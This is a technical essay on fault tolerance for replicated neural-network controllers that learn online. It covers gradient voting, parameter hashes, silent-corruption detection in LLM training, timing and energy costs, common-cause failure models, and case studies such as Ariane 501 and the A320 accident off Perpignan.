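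The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, a company that trains language models for programming, checks for errors during training. Its larger model has 225.8 billion parameters and was trained on 6,144 graphics processors, which held several copies of the model. The copies should always be identical, so the software periodically compares their hashes, mainly to find silent corruption in the arithmetic circuits, which the error-correcting codes that protect memory do not cover.

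In one run, where the overall size of the gradient peaked at about a million, the engineers traced such corruption to a single machine. The same machine had shown only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the values passing through the network were smaller. As with the crosswind parameter, a defect that did little under one workload became obvious under another. Poolside does not say whether the hashes or the huge gradients gave the first warning.

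The hashes also exposed software bugs, including errors in the communication between processors and data races, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Some of the extra matrix calculations performed by the optimiser, Muon, varied from run to run until the engineers switched to deterministic versions. Another bug was in the program that saves and restores the training state. It silently added a conversion that left one copy with its optimiser's decay factors in 64 bits, while all the others used 32. In 32 bits, a factor of 0.95, for example, becomes roughly 0.94999999. The copies drifted apart very slowly, and Poolside's engineers believe such bugs would have been hard to find without the hashes.

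Three replicas on a drone could have the same kinds of bugs, so comparing the hashes would be useful even if the hardware never failed. But the hashes expose a bug only if it makes the replicas differ. If a programmer gets the sign of the reward wrong, all three replicas learn the wrong thing and their hashes still match.

Hashes can also match despite a hardware fault. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that checksums of parameters and optimiser state do not address an error in the gradient calculation that reaches every copy through averaging. In the earlier example, all three replicas would apply −15.8 and stay identical. In a system that averages, hashes therefore work well alongside a gradient vote but are a poor replacement for it.

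If the replicas compare hashes every 100 steps, a corrupted one can keep training for up to 99 steps before the comparison detects it, and until then only the command vote limits its effect. It is safer to write each update to a spare copy of the parameters, compare the hashes, and use the copy only if it matches the majority. The drone flies on its previous parameters during the comparison.

### Repeating a suspicious step

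A single learner has no peers to compare itself with, but it can do the same calculation twice. Altenbernd and colleagues do this only when an update looks abnormal. After each step they measure the typical size of the changes in each group of parameters and take the largest of these figures. Let ΔR be the difference between this figure and the one from the step before, μ the average of ΔR early in training, and ΔG the increase in the gradient's overall size. The software raises an alarm if

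ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG)

where α sets the sensitivity. With their setting of 0.05, the threshold is 20μ when the gradient's size increases by 1, and only 2μ when it increases by 100. An infinite or undefined gradient always raises an alarm. If the gradient shrinks, ΔG counts as zero and the threshold becomes infinite, so the rule misses any finite error that makes the gradient smaller.

After an alarm, the learner repeats the step from the same data and parameters. If the update was legitimately large, the result should be the same. This method was tested on language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with a fault injected about once every 100 steps for 10,000 steps. The faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. With recomputation, all three losses returned to their fault-free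 values, and the monitoring slowed training by about 1%.

These results are encouraging but somewhat overstate how well the method works. The experiments used the two calculations in which faults had the strongest effect, and the researchers switched off fault injection during the repeat, whereas a real defect may still be present. They expect a faulty processor to produce a different result the second time because it rarely schedules its work exactly the same way. But a small control processor with a fixed schedule may well send the same numbers through the same defective circuit and get the same wrong result. With three replicas, an engineer can avoid this by having another replica's processor repeat the step.

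Xia and colleagues later tested the method on two other language models and got weaker results. When each fault corrupted only ten values, the final loss without protection was 0.017 too high in one model and 0.023 too high in the other. Recomputation after abnormal updates reduced the excess to 0.011 and 0.014. The method did much better against large faults, which made unprotected training diverge. In this test, the monitoring slowed fault-free training by 11 to 12% instead of 1%. Xia and colleagues were comparing the method with their own system, TrainSDC, which could have biased the results, but a rule based on large updates plausibly overlooks small errors.

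### Targeted checks in TrainSDC

TrainSDC uses a different check for each kind of fault. It always repeats the calculations that control the model's attention, where faults caused the most lasting damage, and compares short fingerprints of the two results, much as replicas compare hashes.

For most other calculations, TrainSDC measures how much the signal grows or shrinks as it passes through certain layers, and compares the result from each of six processors with the median of the other five. The processors share the same parameters but process different text, so the comparison needs a tolerance. When Xia and colleagues tested one model, the strictest tolerance found all 48 small test faults but also raised an alarm in 33 of 200 healthy steps. The tolerance they chose raised no false alarms in those steps but found only 17 of the 48 faults. If either check raises an alarm, the software discards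 the gradients and repeats the step before the parameters change.

TrainSDC protects the gradient calculation without checking for errors. Gradients are usually very small, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of these bits to 1 does far more harm than flipping a 1 to 0. The software therefore multiplies the loss by 32,768, which scales up every gradient equally and sets more of these bits to 1. It divides the gradients by the same number just before the update. For faults that corrupted ten values, this measure alone reduced the excess loss from 0.017 to 0.0003 in one model and from 0.023 to 0.001 in the other.

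In the full test, the researchers injected 813 faults over 814 training steps. With all three measures in place, the final loss was at most 0.0006 above its fault-free value, even when each fault corrupted 100,000 values. Training took 1.65% longer for one model and 6.76% longer for the other. The two checks caught only 71% and 63% of the faults they were supposed to find. The missed faults evidently did little lasting harm to the loss, but the final parameters differed from those of a fault-free run by 0.02 to 0.15%. This difference hardly matters for a language model, but replicas that have to stay identical would need a repair.

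Multiplying the gradients is probably the best measure for a small control network, because it needs neither an attention mechanism nor a second processor. The best factor depends on the size of the gradients. In a language model, the factor needed only one later adjustment over more than 100,000 steps, but a sudden gust could change the gradients in a drone's controller much faster.

### Running everything twice

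Recalculating every operation would remove the need to guess which errors matter, but simple duplication doubles the computing work. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced the slowdown to 3 to 14% in tests on up to 32 graphics processors, making training 12 to 35% faster than with simple duplication.

Park and colleagues found that large training systems already do much of the duplicate work needed for checking. To save memory, these systems discard the intermediate results of the model's predictions and recalculate them for the gradient. SpareTrain compares the two versions. It does most of the remaining checks while processors are waiting for data from one another. They tested it on three models, including Llama-3-70B, which has about 70 billion parameters.

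After a mismatch, the learner must do a third calculation or skip the step. A permanent defect may also produce the same wrong result twice. The saving depends on the system already calculating its intermediate results twice, as large systems tend to do. A drone's network is small enough to keep those results in memory, so there is no existing second calculation to use.

### Which faults each method finds

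All of these tests ran in ordinary computer clusters or data centres, where training has no control deadline. Rerunning a step there delays the finished language model by a few seconds, but the same delay in a vehicle postpones its adaptation to the wind. The closest test on a controller is still Slooff and colleagues' test of a triplicated traffic-signal table.

The newest work also suggests that detection remains difficult on real hardware. Drawing on 35 million processor-hours, Lei, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) judge in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that earlier methods are either too slow or too inaccurate for training large language models. Another ByteDance paper, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studies how to diagnose the defective processors themselves.

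| Method | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact vote on gradients | Any wrong gradient in one of three replicas, before it reaches the parameters | Errors in the optimiser, and stored errors that do not affect the current gradient |
| Hashes of parameters and optimiser state | Any lasting difference between replicas, including many software bugs | Errors that averaging has already spread to every replica |
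| Recomputing after an abnormal update | Passing faults that cause unusually large changes | Small errors, and defects that repeat themselves |
| Running every operation twice | Passing faults of any size in the calculation | Defects that repeat themselves, and values that were wrong before both runs |
| Robust averaging | A gradient far from the others, even if bad data caused it | Errors within the normal spread of healthy gradients |

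A controller with three replicas could reasonably combine the first two methods. The gradient vote keeps a wrong update out of the parameters, and comparing hashes detects errors that arise later in the optimiser or in memory. Neither method needs a plausibility test for updates, because healthy replicas match exactly.

For the same reason, neither can detect bad training data. Suppose the drone's only accelerometer fails and reports a violent drop that never happened. All three replicas receive the same reading, and each correctly calculates a gradient of −48.0. The vote returns −48.0, as would the median or the average, and the hashes match after the update. Chen and colleagues define a processor as faulty only if it fails to return the correct gradient for its data, so by their definition all three replicas are healthy. A check for abnormal updates might raise an alarm, but repeating the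 calculation would give −48.0 again, and the software would accept the step as genuine.

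## The cost in time, computing and energy

Three replicas that vote on commands and compare training updates do more work in each control period than a single learner. The fourth premise is that they finish this work in time. If they don't, the motors keep running on an old command, and the redundancy itself can cause a failure.

### What grows with the number of instances

In *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, Doran and Veljanovska (2024) estimate that redundancy in neural networks for small devices at least doubles or triples the computing work. In an online learner, most of this work is training, because a training step takes a forward and a backward pass for every flight record it uses, while a command takes one pass through the network.

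The number of messages grows faster than the number of instances. If each of n instances sends its command to all the others, they send n(n − 1) messages, which is 6 for three instances and 20 for five. Tolerating Byzantine faults requires additional messages. In the earlier example, four participants exchanged 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 messages to agree on one sensor reading. The classical algorithm needs seven participants and 6 + 6 × 5 + 6 × 5 × 4 = 156 messages per reading to tolerate two Byzantine faults without signatures.

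| Cost | Growth with n instances |
|---|---|
| Computing commands and updates | In proportion to n |
| Memory for parameters and optimiser state | In proportion to n |
| Exchanging commands | n messages to a single voter, n(n − 1) if every instance has its own voter |
| Agreeing on a sensor reading | About n² messages to survive one Byzantine fault, about n³ to survive two |
| Voting | Up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, each very short |
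| Power and weight | In proportion to n for the computers, faster for the power needed to fly |
| Engineering effort | Little extra for each added replica, almost in proportion to n for instances with separate designs |

Memory is rarely the problem for a small policy. Between the hidden layers of the Zurich policy, three copies of the parameters and their optimiser averages take up about 9.4 megabytes.

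Extra weight matters more on a drone, because the power a rotorcraft needs to hover rises with its weight to the power of 1.5. Suppose a 500-gram drone uses 100 watts to hover and 10 watts for its computer. Adding two more computers, each weighing 50 grams and using 10 watts, raises the hovering power to 131 watts and the total from 110 to 161 watts, which cuts the flight time by about a third. Lifting the added computers takes more than half of the extra power.

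### A budget for ten milliseconds

The figures in this budget are illustrative. Three replicas on separate processors control a drone with a control period of 10 milliseconds.

| Step | Duration | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a command | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Exchange commands | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Vote | 0.2 ms | 3.2 ms |
| Remainder for training and reserve | 6.8 ms | 10 ms |

A training step of 15 milliseconds would not fit in one period even if the processor did nothing else. The usual solution is to run training in the background and to vote on commands in every period but on updates less often. If training gets 3 milliseconds per period, a step takes five periods, and 3.8 milliseconds of each period remain in reserve for slow runs. The operating system must interrupt training whenever a new sensor reading arrives.

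Voting on complete gradients would also take too long. Sending the 1-megabyte gradient for the parameters between the Zurich policy's hidden layers takes at least 8.4 milliseconds over a one-gigabit network. A 32-byte hash of the gradient takes less than a microsecond to send, plus the network's fixed delay. The replicas can therefore exchange hashes routinely and send a full gradient only to a replica whose hash differs from the other two.

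Suppose the replicas compare their stored parameters every tenth period. A replica that suffers a fault just after a comparison then flies with a wrong parameter for up to 100 milliseconds, or ten commands. The command vote masks its errors unless a second replica fails in the same interval. If each replica has a fault once in 100 hours on average, the chance that one of the other two fails within those 100 milliseconds is

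2 × 0.1 s / 360,000 s ≈ 0.0000006

or about 1 in 1.8 million. If the corruption went unnoticed for an hour, the chance would be about 2%. Comparing updates less often than commands therefore costs little protection, provided that the faults are independent.

### How long the voter should wait

Healthy instances sometimes finish late, for example because the operating system interrupts them. Suppose each one misses the deadline in 1% of periods, independently of the others. A voter that waits for all three then misses the deadline in about 3% of periods (1 − 0.99³). At 100 periods per second, that is about three missed commands a second, compared with one for a single instance.

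A voter that accepts the first two answers, provided they agree, fails only when at least two instances are late:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The voter misses a command in 0.03% of periods, or once every 34 seconds. But if one instance is faulty and sends wrong commands on time, the voter needs both healthy instances to be on time too, and it misses 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of periods. The vote still masks the wrong commands, but missed commands become 67 times as frequent.

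A late answer can still help diagnose faults, but it must not reach the motors. *Axo*, a protocol for replicated controllers, discards delayed commands. It then needs enough commands to arrive on time, so it also detects and recovers replicas that crash or run late.

These figures assume that delays are independent, which is less true when the instances share processors. Suppose a common cause, such as a busy memory bus, delays all three instances together in 0.5% of periods, and each is still late 1% of the time overall. Accepting the first two answers then misses the deadline in about 0.51% of periods instead of 0.03%. If every delay affects all three instances, the rule misses the deadline in 1% of periods, the same as a single instance. On a single processor core, the instances would also have to run one after another, so computing the commands would take 6 milliseconds instead of 2,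 and a delay in the first would hold up the other two.

Replicas can run well on separate cores of one machine if nothing else disturbs them. Matović (2024), in *Cybersecurity of Critical Information Infrastructure and Control*, ran up to 19 replicas on a server with 24 cores. With 19 replicas, the voter waited only about 25 microseconds on average between the first answer and the last. The server ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee response times, so the average is a poor guide to the worst case.

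Another way to avoid waiting is lockstep, in which two or more processors execute the same instructions no more than two clock cycles apart while a circuit compares them. Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* that without lockstep, two similar neural networks may well finish at different times. They began to build lockstep engines for neural networks, and their timing measurements were preliminary. Doran and Veljanovska explain that a lockstep processor usually resets after an error. In a car's anti-lock brakes, a reset returns control to the driver, but a drone that resets its only controller in flight has no such fallback.

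### Measured overheads

Voting on a single chip takes microseconds. In the quadrotor software of Ulbrich and colleagues, which has a control period of 9 milliseconds, a plain voter took 10.2 microseconds. The version that makes voting errors detectable took 77.6 microseconds, plus 21.9 for encoding and decoding, which together make up about 1% of the control period.

Repeating the calculations took much more computing. All the drone's software used about 41% of its processor, so running three copies of everything would have required 123%. Flight control used only about 8%, and tripling that part alone kept the total below 60%. Navigation and surveillance could run as single copies because their errors either do not affect the drone's attitude or can be overridden. Training is harder to leave as a single copy because a wrong update changes the flight control.

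Voting between separate computers is slower. Stoffel (2025), in *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a system for driverless trucks in which two computers run the same program and compare hashes of their results over Ethernet. Comparing the hashes took about 0.2 milliseconds and sending them about 1.7, which would use 19% of a 10-millisecond period. For a lane-detection network that needed 90 milliseconds per image on average, the overhead was 6%. The overhead rose to up to 16% after a program moved to a back-up computer, mainly because of extra network traffic and imperfectly synchronised clocks.

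The worst execution time was 234.7 milliseconds, which Stoffel considers unacceptable for a production system. Such outliers matter more than the average because a controller has to meet its deadline in every period. He expects a strict real-time operating system to remove the interrupts that cause many of the delays.

Byzantine agreement can also meet a tight deadline. *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations*, by Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues, describes a system of protective relays, which disconnect endangered equipment from the grid. The system keeps working after an attacker has broken into a relay, and it responds within a quarter of a power cycle (4.167 milliseconds). A later design, described in *ByzSec* by Bonebrake, Sebastian Cardenas and colleagues (2024), met the performance requirements of a 345-kilovolt protection scheme in tests. A relay's decision needs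 far less computing than a neural network's command, so these results are good evidence of how fast agreement can be, but not of the total time a learning controller needs.

On graphics processors, checking a calculation can take less computation than repeating it. Much of a neural network's work is multiplying a matrix of parameters by a list of inputs, and a checksum can test the result. For example, multiplying a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the inputs 5 and 6 gives the outputs 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The column sums of the matrix are 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a fault changes one output, the two totals differ. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this check adds one row to the 512 already calculated, whereas duplication repeats all 512.

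*Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) found that duplication took more time than checksums even when the processor spent most of its time waiting for data from memory, which left its arithmetic circuits partly idle and able to do the duplicate work. However, a learner that uses checksums has to recalculate the column sums after every update. If it does so from a parameter that is already corrupted, the check will pass.

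Some hardware lets the engineer choose when to use redundancy. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a neural-network accelerator for satellites that switches between a performance mode and a redundancy mode. In the redundancy mode, two arrays of circuits receive the same inputs one clock cycle apart, so that a brief disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. A learning controller could compute its commands in the redundancy mode and train in the faster performance mode, but its updates would then need another check.

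Designers can also protect only part of a network. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) describes a tool by Bertoa and colleagues that finds the most sensitive channels and triples only those, while keeping the accuracy the user asks for. Doran and Veljanovska cite earlier research which concluded that partial replication cannot guarantee reliable execution and that any benefit depends heavily on the particular network. In an online learner, training can also change which channels are sensitive, so a selection made before take-off may protect the wrong ones later in the flight.

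### Starting the third channel only on disagreement

Two healthy replicas nearly always agree, so most of the third replica's work is unnecessary. Ulbrich and colleagues also tested a version that runs two replicas and starts the third only when they disagree. The extra time for their protective measures fell from 7.1% under ordinary triple redundancy to 3.2% in periods without a fault, but rose to 15.1% in periods with one.

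Running the third replica only when the first two disagree lowers the average load but not the time the engineer must reserve. In the illustrative budget, the first vote finishes after 3.2 milliseconds. If it fails, running the third replica, exchanging its result and voting again take another 3.2 milliseconds, so the command is ready after 6.4. Training can use the second 3.2 milliseconds in most periods, but not when the first two replicas disagree.

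The spare also needs an up-to-date state. In the quadrotor software, copying it from one of the two active replicas at the start of each period took 6 microseconds. A learner's spare would need new parameters after every update, and sending them over a one-gigabit network takes at least 8.4 milliseconds. If the spare trained alongside the others instead, most of the saving would disappear. As with a repaired replica, the active replicas should compare hashes before every copy so that the spare does not receive a corrupted parameter.

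Stoffel applies the same idea to a whole vehicle. A driving system that needs 10 computers without redundancy would need 30 with three of each. His design runs every program on two computers and shares one back-up among all of them, for a total of 21 computers. When a program's two results differ, the back-up runs the program again to identify the faulty computer and then takes its place.

This took up to 3.2 seconds, partly because the back-up had to fetch and process stored sensor data over the network. Stoffel calculated that the truck would travel more than 50 metres in that time without a valid result from the affected program. The same delay would last 320 of the drone's control periods. He ran each test once, on only 1,000 samples.

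The design works only for programs that need no memory of earlier inputs, which excludes an online learner. Stoffel suggests extending it so that either the active computers send their state to the back-up after every calculation, or the back-up replays stored data until it reaches the same state. For a learner, the second option means repeating every training step since the last saved copy, while the vehicle waits for a decision.

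A cascade, in which a second network runs only if the first is unlikely to be right, can resemble voting but offers no protection against hardware faults. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues tested one on 12,630 images of road signs in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*. A separate classifier judged whether the first network could handle each image, and passed 41.7% of them on to the next stage. With two further stages and an option to give no answer, wrong answers fell from 37.5% to 7.9%, but the system left 28% of the images undecided. When the first network handled an image alone, the system had no second result to compare, so a processor fault could have changed the answer unnoticed.

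### Control with f + 1 instances

Masking f faults within one control period requires 2f + 1 instances. *Consensual Resilient Control* (Matovic, Graczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that needs as few as f + 1 because it spreads the vote over several periods. The scheme relies on many machines remaining stable when a few commands are missing.

Suppose there are two replicas and only one is faulty at a time. In the first period, both replicas compute the same command, and the voter passes it on. In the second period, replica 1 is faulty and the commands differ. The voter cannot identify the correct one, so it issues no new command, and the motors hold the previous one. The system resets both replicas, and in the third period they process the second period's sensor readings again. Replica 1 now computes the correct command. Because this matches the command replica 2 computed in the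 second period, the voter passes it on, even if replica 2 fails in the third period.

For n replicas, at least n − f are healthy in each period, and the voter needs f + 1 matching answers. The number of periods it may need is therefore

k = (f + 1) / (n − f), rounded up

Handling one fault takes up to two periods with two replicas and one period with three. Handling two faults takes up to three periods with three replicas, two with four, and one with five. Matović cites research showing that some electric steering systems can miss as many as 17 deadlines in a row, which is more than enough for these delays. A small drone can tolerate fewer missed deadlines because its attitude changes quickly.

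Matović tested the scheme on a cart that balances an upright rod, with control periods of 7 milliseconds. In one recorded sequence, the motor was running at 66% of full power when a fault prevented agreement. It stayed at 66% for another period, then dropped to 8.3% once the voter had two matching answers. A program created the faults by inserting wrong values, so the tests show that the voting procedure works but don't measure how often real faults would defeat it.

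The scheme can fail if the same wrong command appears twice, which is unlikely for two random faults. The voter makes this even less likely by sending each replica a new random number in every period, which the replica must combine with its answer. A processor with one permanently defective circuit might still pass this test and repeat its wrong answer in the next period. Matović does not include replacing permanently faulty replicas in the scheme.

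Resetting the replicas in every period has to be very fast. Starting a new process took 329 microseconds on the small computer that controlled the cart. Matović avoids starting new processes by keeping the state a replica needs after a reset in protected shared memory, which only the voter can change. A reset then only returns the program to the start of its control loop. For the balancing controller, whose state is only a few numbers, proposing the new state took 0.39 microseconds and the voter's update took 0.034 microseconds.

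The overhead grows in proportion to the amount of data the controller keeps in memory. It stayed below 2 milliseconds in a test modelled on a power-grid controller that keeps 420 kilobytes. The parameters and optimiser averages of the Zurich-sized learner take up about 7.5 times as much memory, so the overhead could approach 15 milliseconds, which is longer than the control period in the budget above. The engineer would therefore have to treat the parameters as fixed during control and vote on updates separately.

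Two replicas are better suited to training than to control. If their updates differ, both can repeat the step while the drone keeps flying with its previous parameters. An engineer could therefore run three replicas for commands but train only two, copying each update to the third once the two agree. This would cut the training work by a third compared with training all three. However, adaptation would stop if one of the two training replicas failed permanently, unless the third took over its training.

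## Errors that every instance shares

Replicas can agree on an update that is correctly calculated but harmful, as in the example of the failed accelerometer. Comparing instances cannot test the fifth premise, that what the majority has learned is safe.

A shared error appears in several instances at once from one cause. Engineers call it a common-mode or common-cause failure. In a group of three, an error shared by two instances decides the vote.

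### Where shared errors come from

Ordinary replicas can fail together if they share a power supply, a program or a sensor. Replicas that learn online also share experience, so they can learn the same errors.

The simplest cause of a shared error is a biased sensor that supplies every instance. Accurate sensors can also cause one if they record an unrepresentative stretch of operation. For example, training on an hour of calm flying may weaken a drone's responses to gusts in all three replicas at the same time.

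The objective may also be wrong. Suppose a drone's reward depends only on how closely it follows its path. All three replicas may learn rapid thrust corrections that reduce the error by a millimetre but overheat the motors, and their reward would still rise. A flaw in the learning rule affects every replica too. If the learning rate is too high for the conditions, identical replicas overshoot by the same amount at every step.

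An attacker can poison the data by altering or adding records so that the learner trains on something false. This can be more harmful than a sensor bias, which may happen to be harmless, because the attacker can choose the changes that do the most damage.

The group's own past actions also affect the data it learns from. Suppose a car brakes hard on a patch of oil and skids, and all three replicas lower their estimate of how well hard braking works. They then stop braking hard, so no later record corrects the estimate. The passive learners of Ostrovski and colleagues had the same problem with actions that another learner never tried. In a voted group, even an instance that still chose hard braking could not test it, because the other two would outvote it.

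Building the instances differently helps prevent a shared error only if the difference removes the error's cause. For example, giving three instances separate speed sensors does not correct a badly chosen reward.

### A speed sensor that slowly reads low

Suppose a car with three healthy replicas has to hold 25 metres per second (90 km/h). Its only speed sensor starts to read low, and the error grows by 1% every ten minutes, reaching 10% after 100 minutes. The replicas keep the reading at 25, so the car is then travelling at 25/0.9, or 27.8 metres per second (100 km/h).

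Each replica also trains a model of how the car responds to the throttle. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so it is now 23% higher than at the intended speed. In the records, the car seems to need more throttle than before to hold 25 metres per second. All three replicas therefore learn to compensate for extra drag that does not exist at that speed.

A fixed controller that corrects persistent errors would drive just as fast as one that learns online. But a fixed model of the car would predict less throttle than the car now needs, and an engineer could treat the growing gap as a warning. Online learning removes this warning by fitting the model to the faulty readings. After a mechanic replaces the sensor, the false compensation stays in the model's parameters until further training corrects it.

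The three replicas issue identical commands throughout. Instances that learn separately can be even more misleading. Suppose their throttle commands initially differ by 4 percentage points, and training on the shared records halves the difference every 25 minutes. The braking distances below assume a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared.

| Time | Speed reading | True speed | Braking distance | Difference between commands |
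|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 m/s | 25.0 m/s | 39 m | 4 points |
| 50 minutes | 25 m/s | 26.3 m/s | 43 m | 1 point |
| 100 minutes | 25 m/s | 27.8 m/s | 48 m | 0.25 points |

An operator who watched only the disagreement between instances would think the system was getting more reliable, even though the car needed 9 more metres to stop.

The reason is simple algebra. Write each instance's command as

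command = correct command + b + e

where b is the error that all instances share and e is the instance's own error. Subtracting one command from another removes b, so the difference between two instances contains no information about it. Averaging more instances shrinks the contribution of e and leaves b as it was. Agreement measures how consistent the instances are with one another.

### The beta-factor model

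The beta factor model is a standard way for reliability engineers to include shared causes in their calculations. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the documentation of a reliability program, describes it as the most basic model, in which every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from such a cause.

Let p be the probability that one instance fails during a mission. A shared failure then has probability βp, and each instance fails on its own with probability q = (1 − β)p. Three instances with a majority vote fail with probability

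P = βp + (1 − βp)(3q² − 2q³)

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, compared with 0.0003 for fully independent failures. PTC's version of the model neglects multiple independent failures, which is reasonable here because the shared cause accounts for four fifths of the total.

The next table gives failures per million missions when a single instance would fail 10,000 times.

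| β | Three instances | Five instances | Shared failures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 392 | 110 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,241 | 1,007 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 5,074 | 5,001 | 5,000 |

At β = 0.1, going from three instances to five reduces the failures by less than a fifth, and no number of instances brings them below 1,000. Keeping three instances and cutting β to 0.01 removes more than two thirds of the failures. The limit holds strictly only for causes that affect every instance, as the model assumes. A cause that affects only two instances would make a group of three fail, but not a group of five.

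Choosing β is the hard part. Engineers usually estimate it from failure records of similar equipment or from checklists about design, operation and maintenance. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of digital control in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy. β is 1 for such faults and for failures caused by what identical replicas learn, so the overall β depends on the proportion of failures that come from learning rather than hardware. If learning causes half of them, β is at least 0.5, and three replicas fail about half as often as one.

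There is no reference value for this proportion, β, for a controller that learns in operation, and it is unlikely to stay constant. To show with 95% confidence that shared failures occur in fewer than 1 mission in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 missions without a shared failure. A controller that trained on every mission would have changed its parameters thousands of times by then, so most of the evidence would concern parameters it no longer uses. Operating logs also tend to make β look too small. A voter records disagreements, but instances that make the same error agree, so the error goes unrecorded unless someone notices the harm. Copying one instance's parameters into another to repair it can also raise β.

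I would therefore not trust any single value of β for an online learner.

 A calculation that uses a range of values is safer, and the upper end of the range should be high.

### Ariane 501

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, failed after about 40 seconds. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran alongside it as a backup.

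Both units ran a routine for aligning the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but continued for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from the older Ariane 4. The software converted one of its results, which depended on horizontal velocity, from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded this limit and the conversion caused an error. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error.

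The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond cycle later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

Shutting down a unit and switching to its backup makes sense when a part breaks. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, the programme's culture considered only random hardware failures, and this rule switched off two healthy units. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out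 of the units' requirements, and nobody tested the units with simulated data from it. The board found that such a test would have exposed the problem.

The case shows how quickly a shared design error can defeat redundancy. A third identical unit would presumably have shut down too. The system had no majority vote and nothing in it learned, so the case is evidence only about identical software. But it resembles the problem of unrepresentative experience, since the software had worked well on Ariane 4 and failed in conditions that Ariane 4 never met.

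ESA announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the units would no longer shut down their processors on detecting a fault. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* gives the more general rule that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. With an online learner, the sensor should also mark data it sends after detecting a fault as doubtful, so that the instances can use them for control without training on them.

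### The A320 accident off Perpignan

Unlike the Ariane units, which stopped working, two sensors on an Airbus A320 kept sending plausible readings. *Information Sheet I*, from the French air-accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes a flight on 27 November 2008 to check the aircraft's systems at the end of a lease. The aircraft crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board.

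The sensors measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. A wing stalls when this angle becomes too large. According to the bureau's final report, whose findings Albright (2016) reproduces, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the sensors, and water had entered two of the three. The water froze in cruise. Within about two minutes both sensors stuck, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, normal values for cruise. The third sensor still worked, but the monitoring system gave no warning.

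The crew later slowed the aircraft to test its automatic protection against stalling. The two frozen sensors had disabled the protection, but the crew waited for it to act as the speed fell. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, which indicates that the third sensor was working at that moment. The crew then lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

The frozen sensors were only one of several causes. The Airbus manual specifies this test at 14,000 feet, but the crew improvised it at a few thousand feet. The crew also lacked training and experience in such flights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the bureau's report.

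One check did reveal an inconsistency. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two results differed enough to trigger a message asking the crew to check the weight, but the crew did not notice the message. The comparison exposed the inconsistency because the water could not affect the second calculation.

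Pen Test Partners, a security firm, describes a similar incident on an Airbus A321 registered as D-AIDP. Two sensors stuck at the same incorrect reading, so the voting algorithm discarded the only valid reading. In this case the protection acted when it should not have, and the aircraft descended without a command from the pilots. A US Department of Transportation rule requires certain aircraft of this family to have new control computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

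The Perpignan accident is the closer parallel to a voted controller, because one careless wash gave two of three sensors the same error. No part of this aircraft learned either, but a learning controller might have done worse with the same readings. Its records would have shown the angle of attack staying near 4 degrees at every speed, so it could have learned a false relation between angle of attack and speed and kept it after the ice in the sensors melted.

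### Learners that train on their own majority

Most recent experiments on learners misled by agreement use language models. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, treats the most common answer as correct and trains itself to give it more often. The repeated answers correspond to the instances' votes, and no outside source checks them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the errors of a majority vote over a model's answers into two parts. One is chance variation in a limited sample, which more votes reduce. The other is bias, where the model favours a wrong answer and more votes make that answer more likely to win. For example, if there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the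 time with 3 votes, 87% with 31 and 98% with 101.

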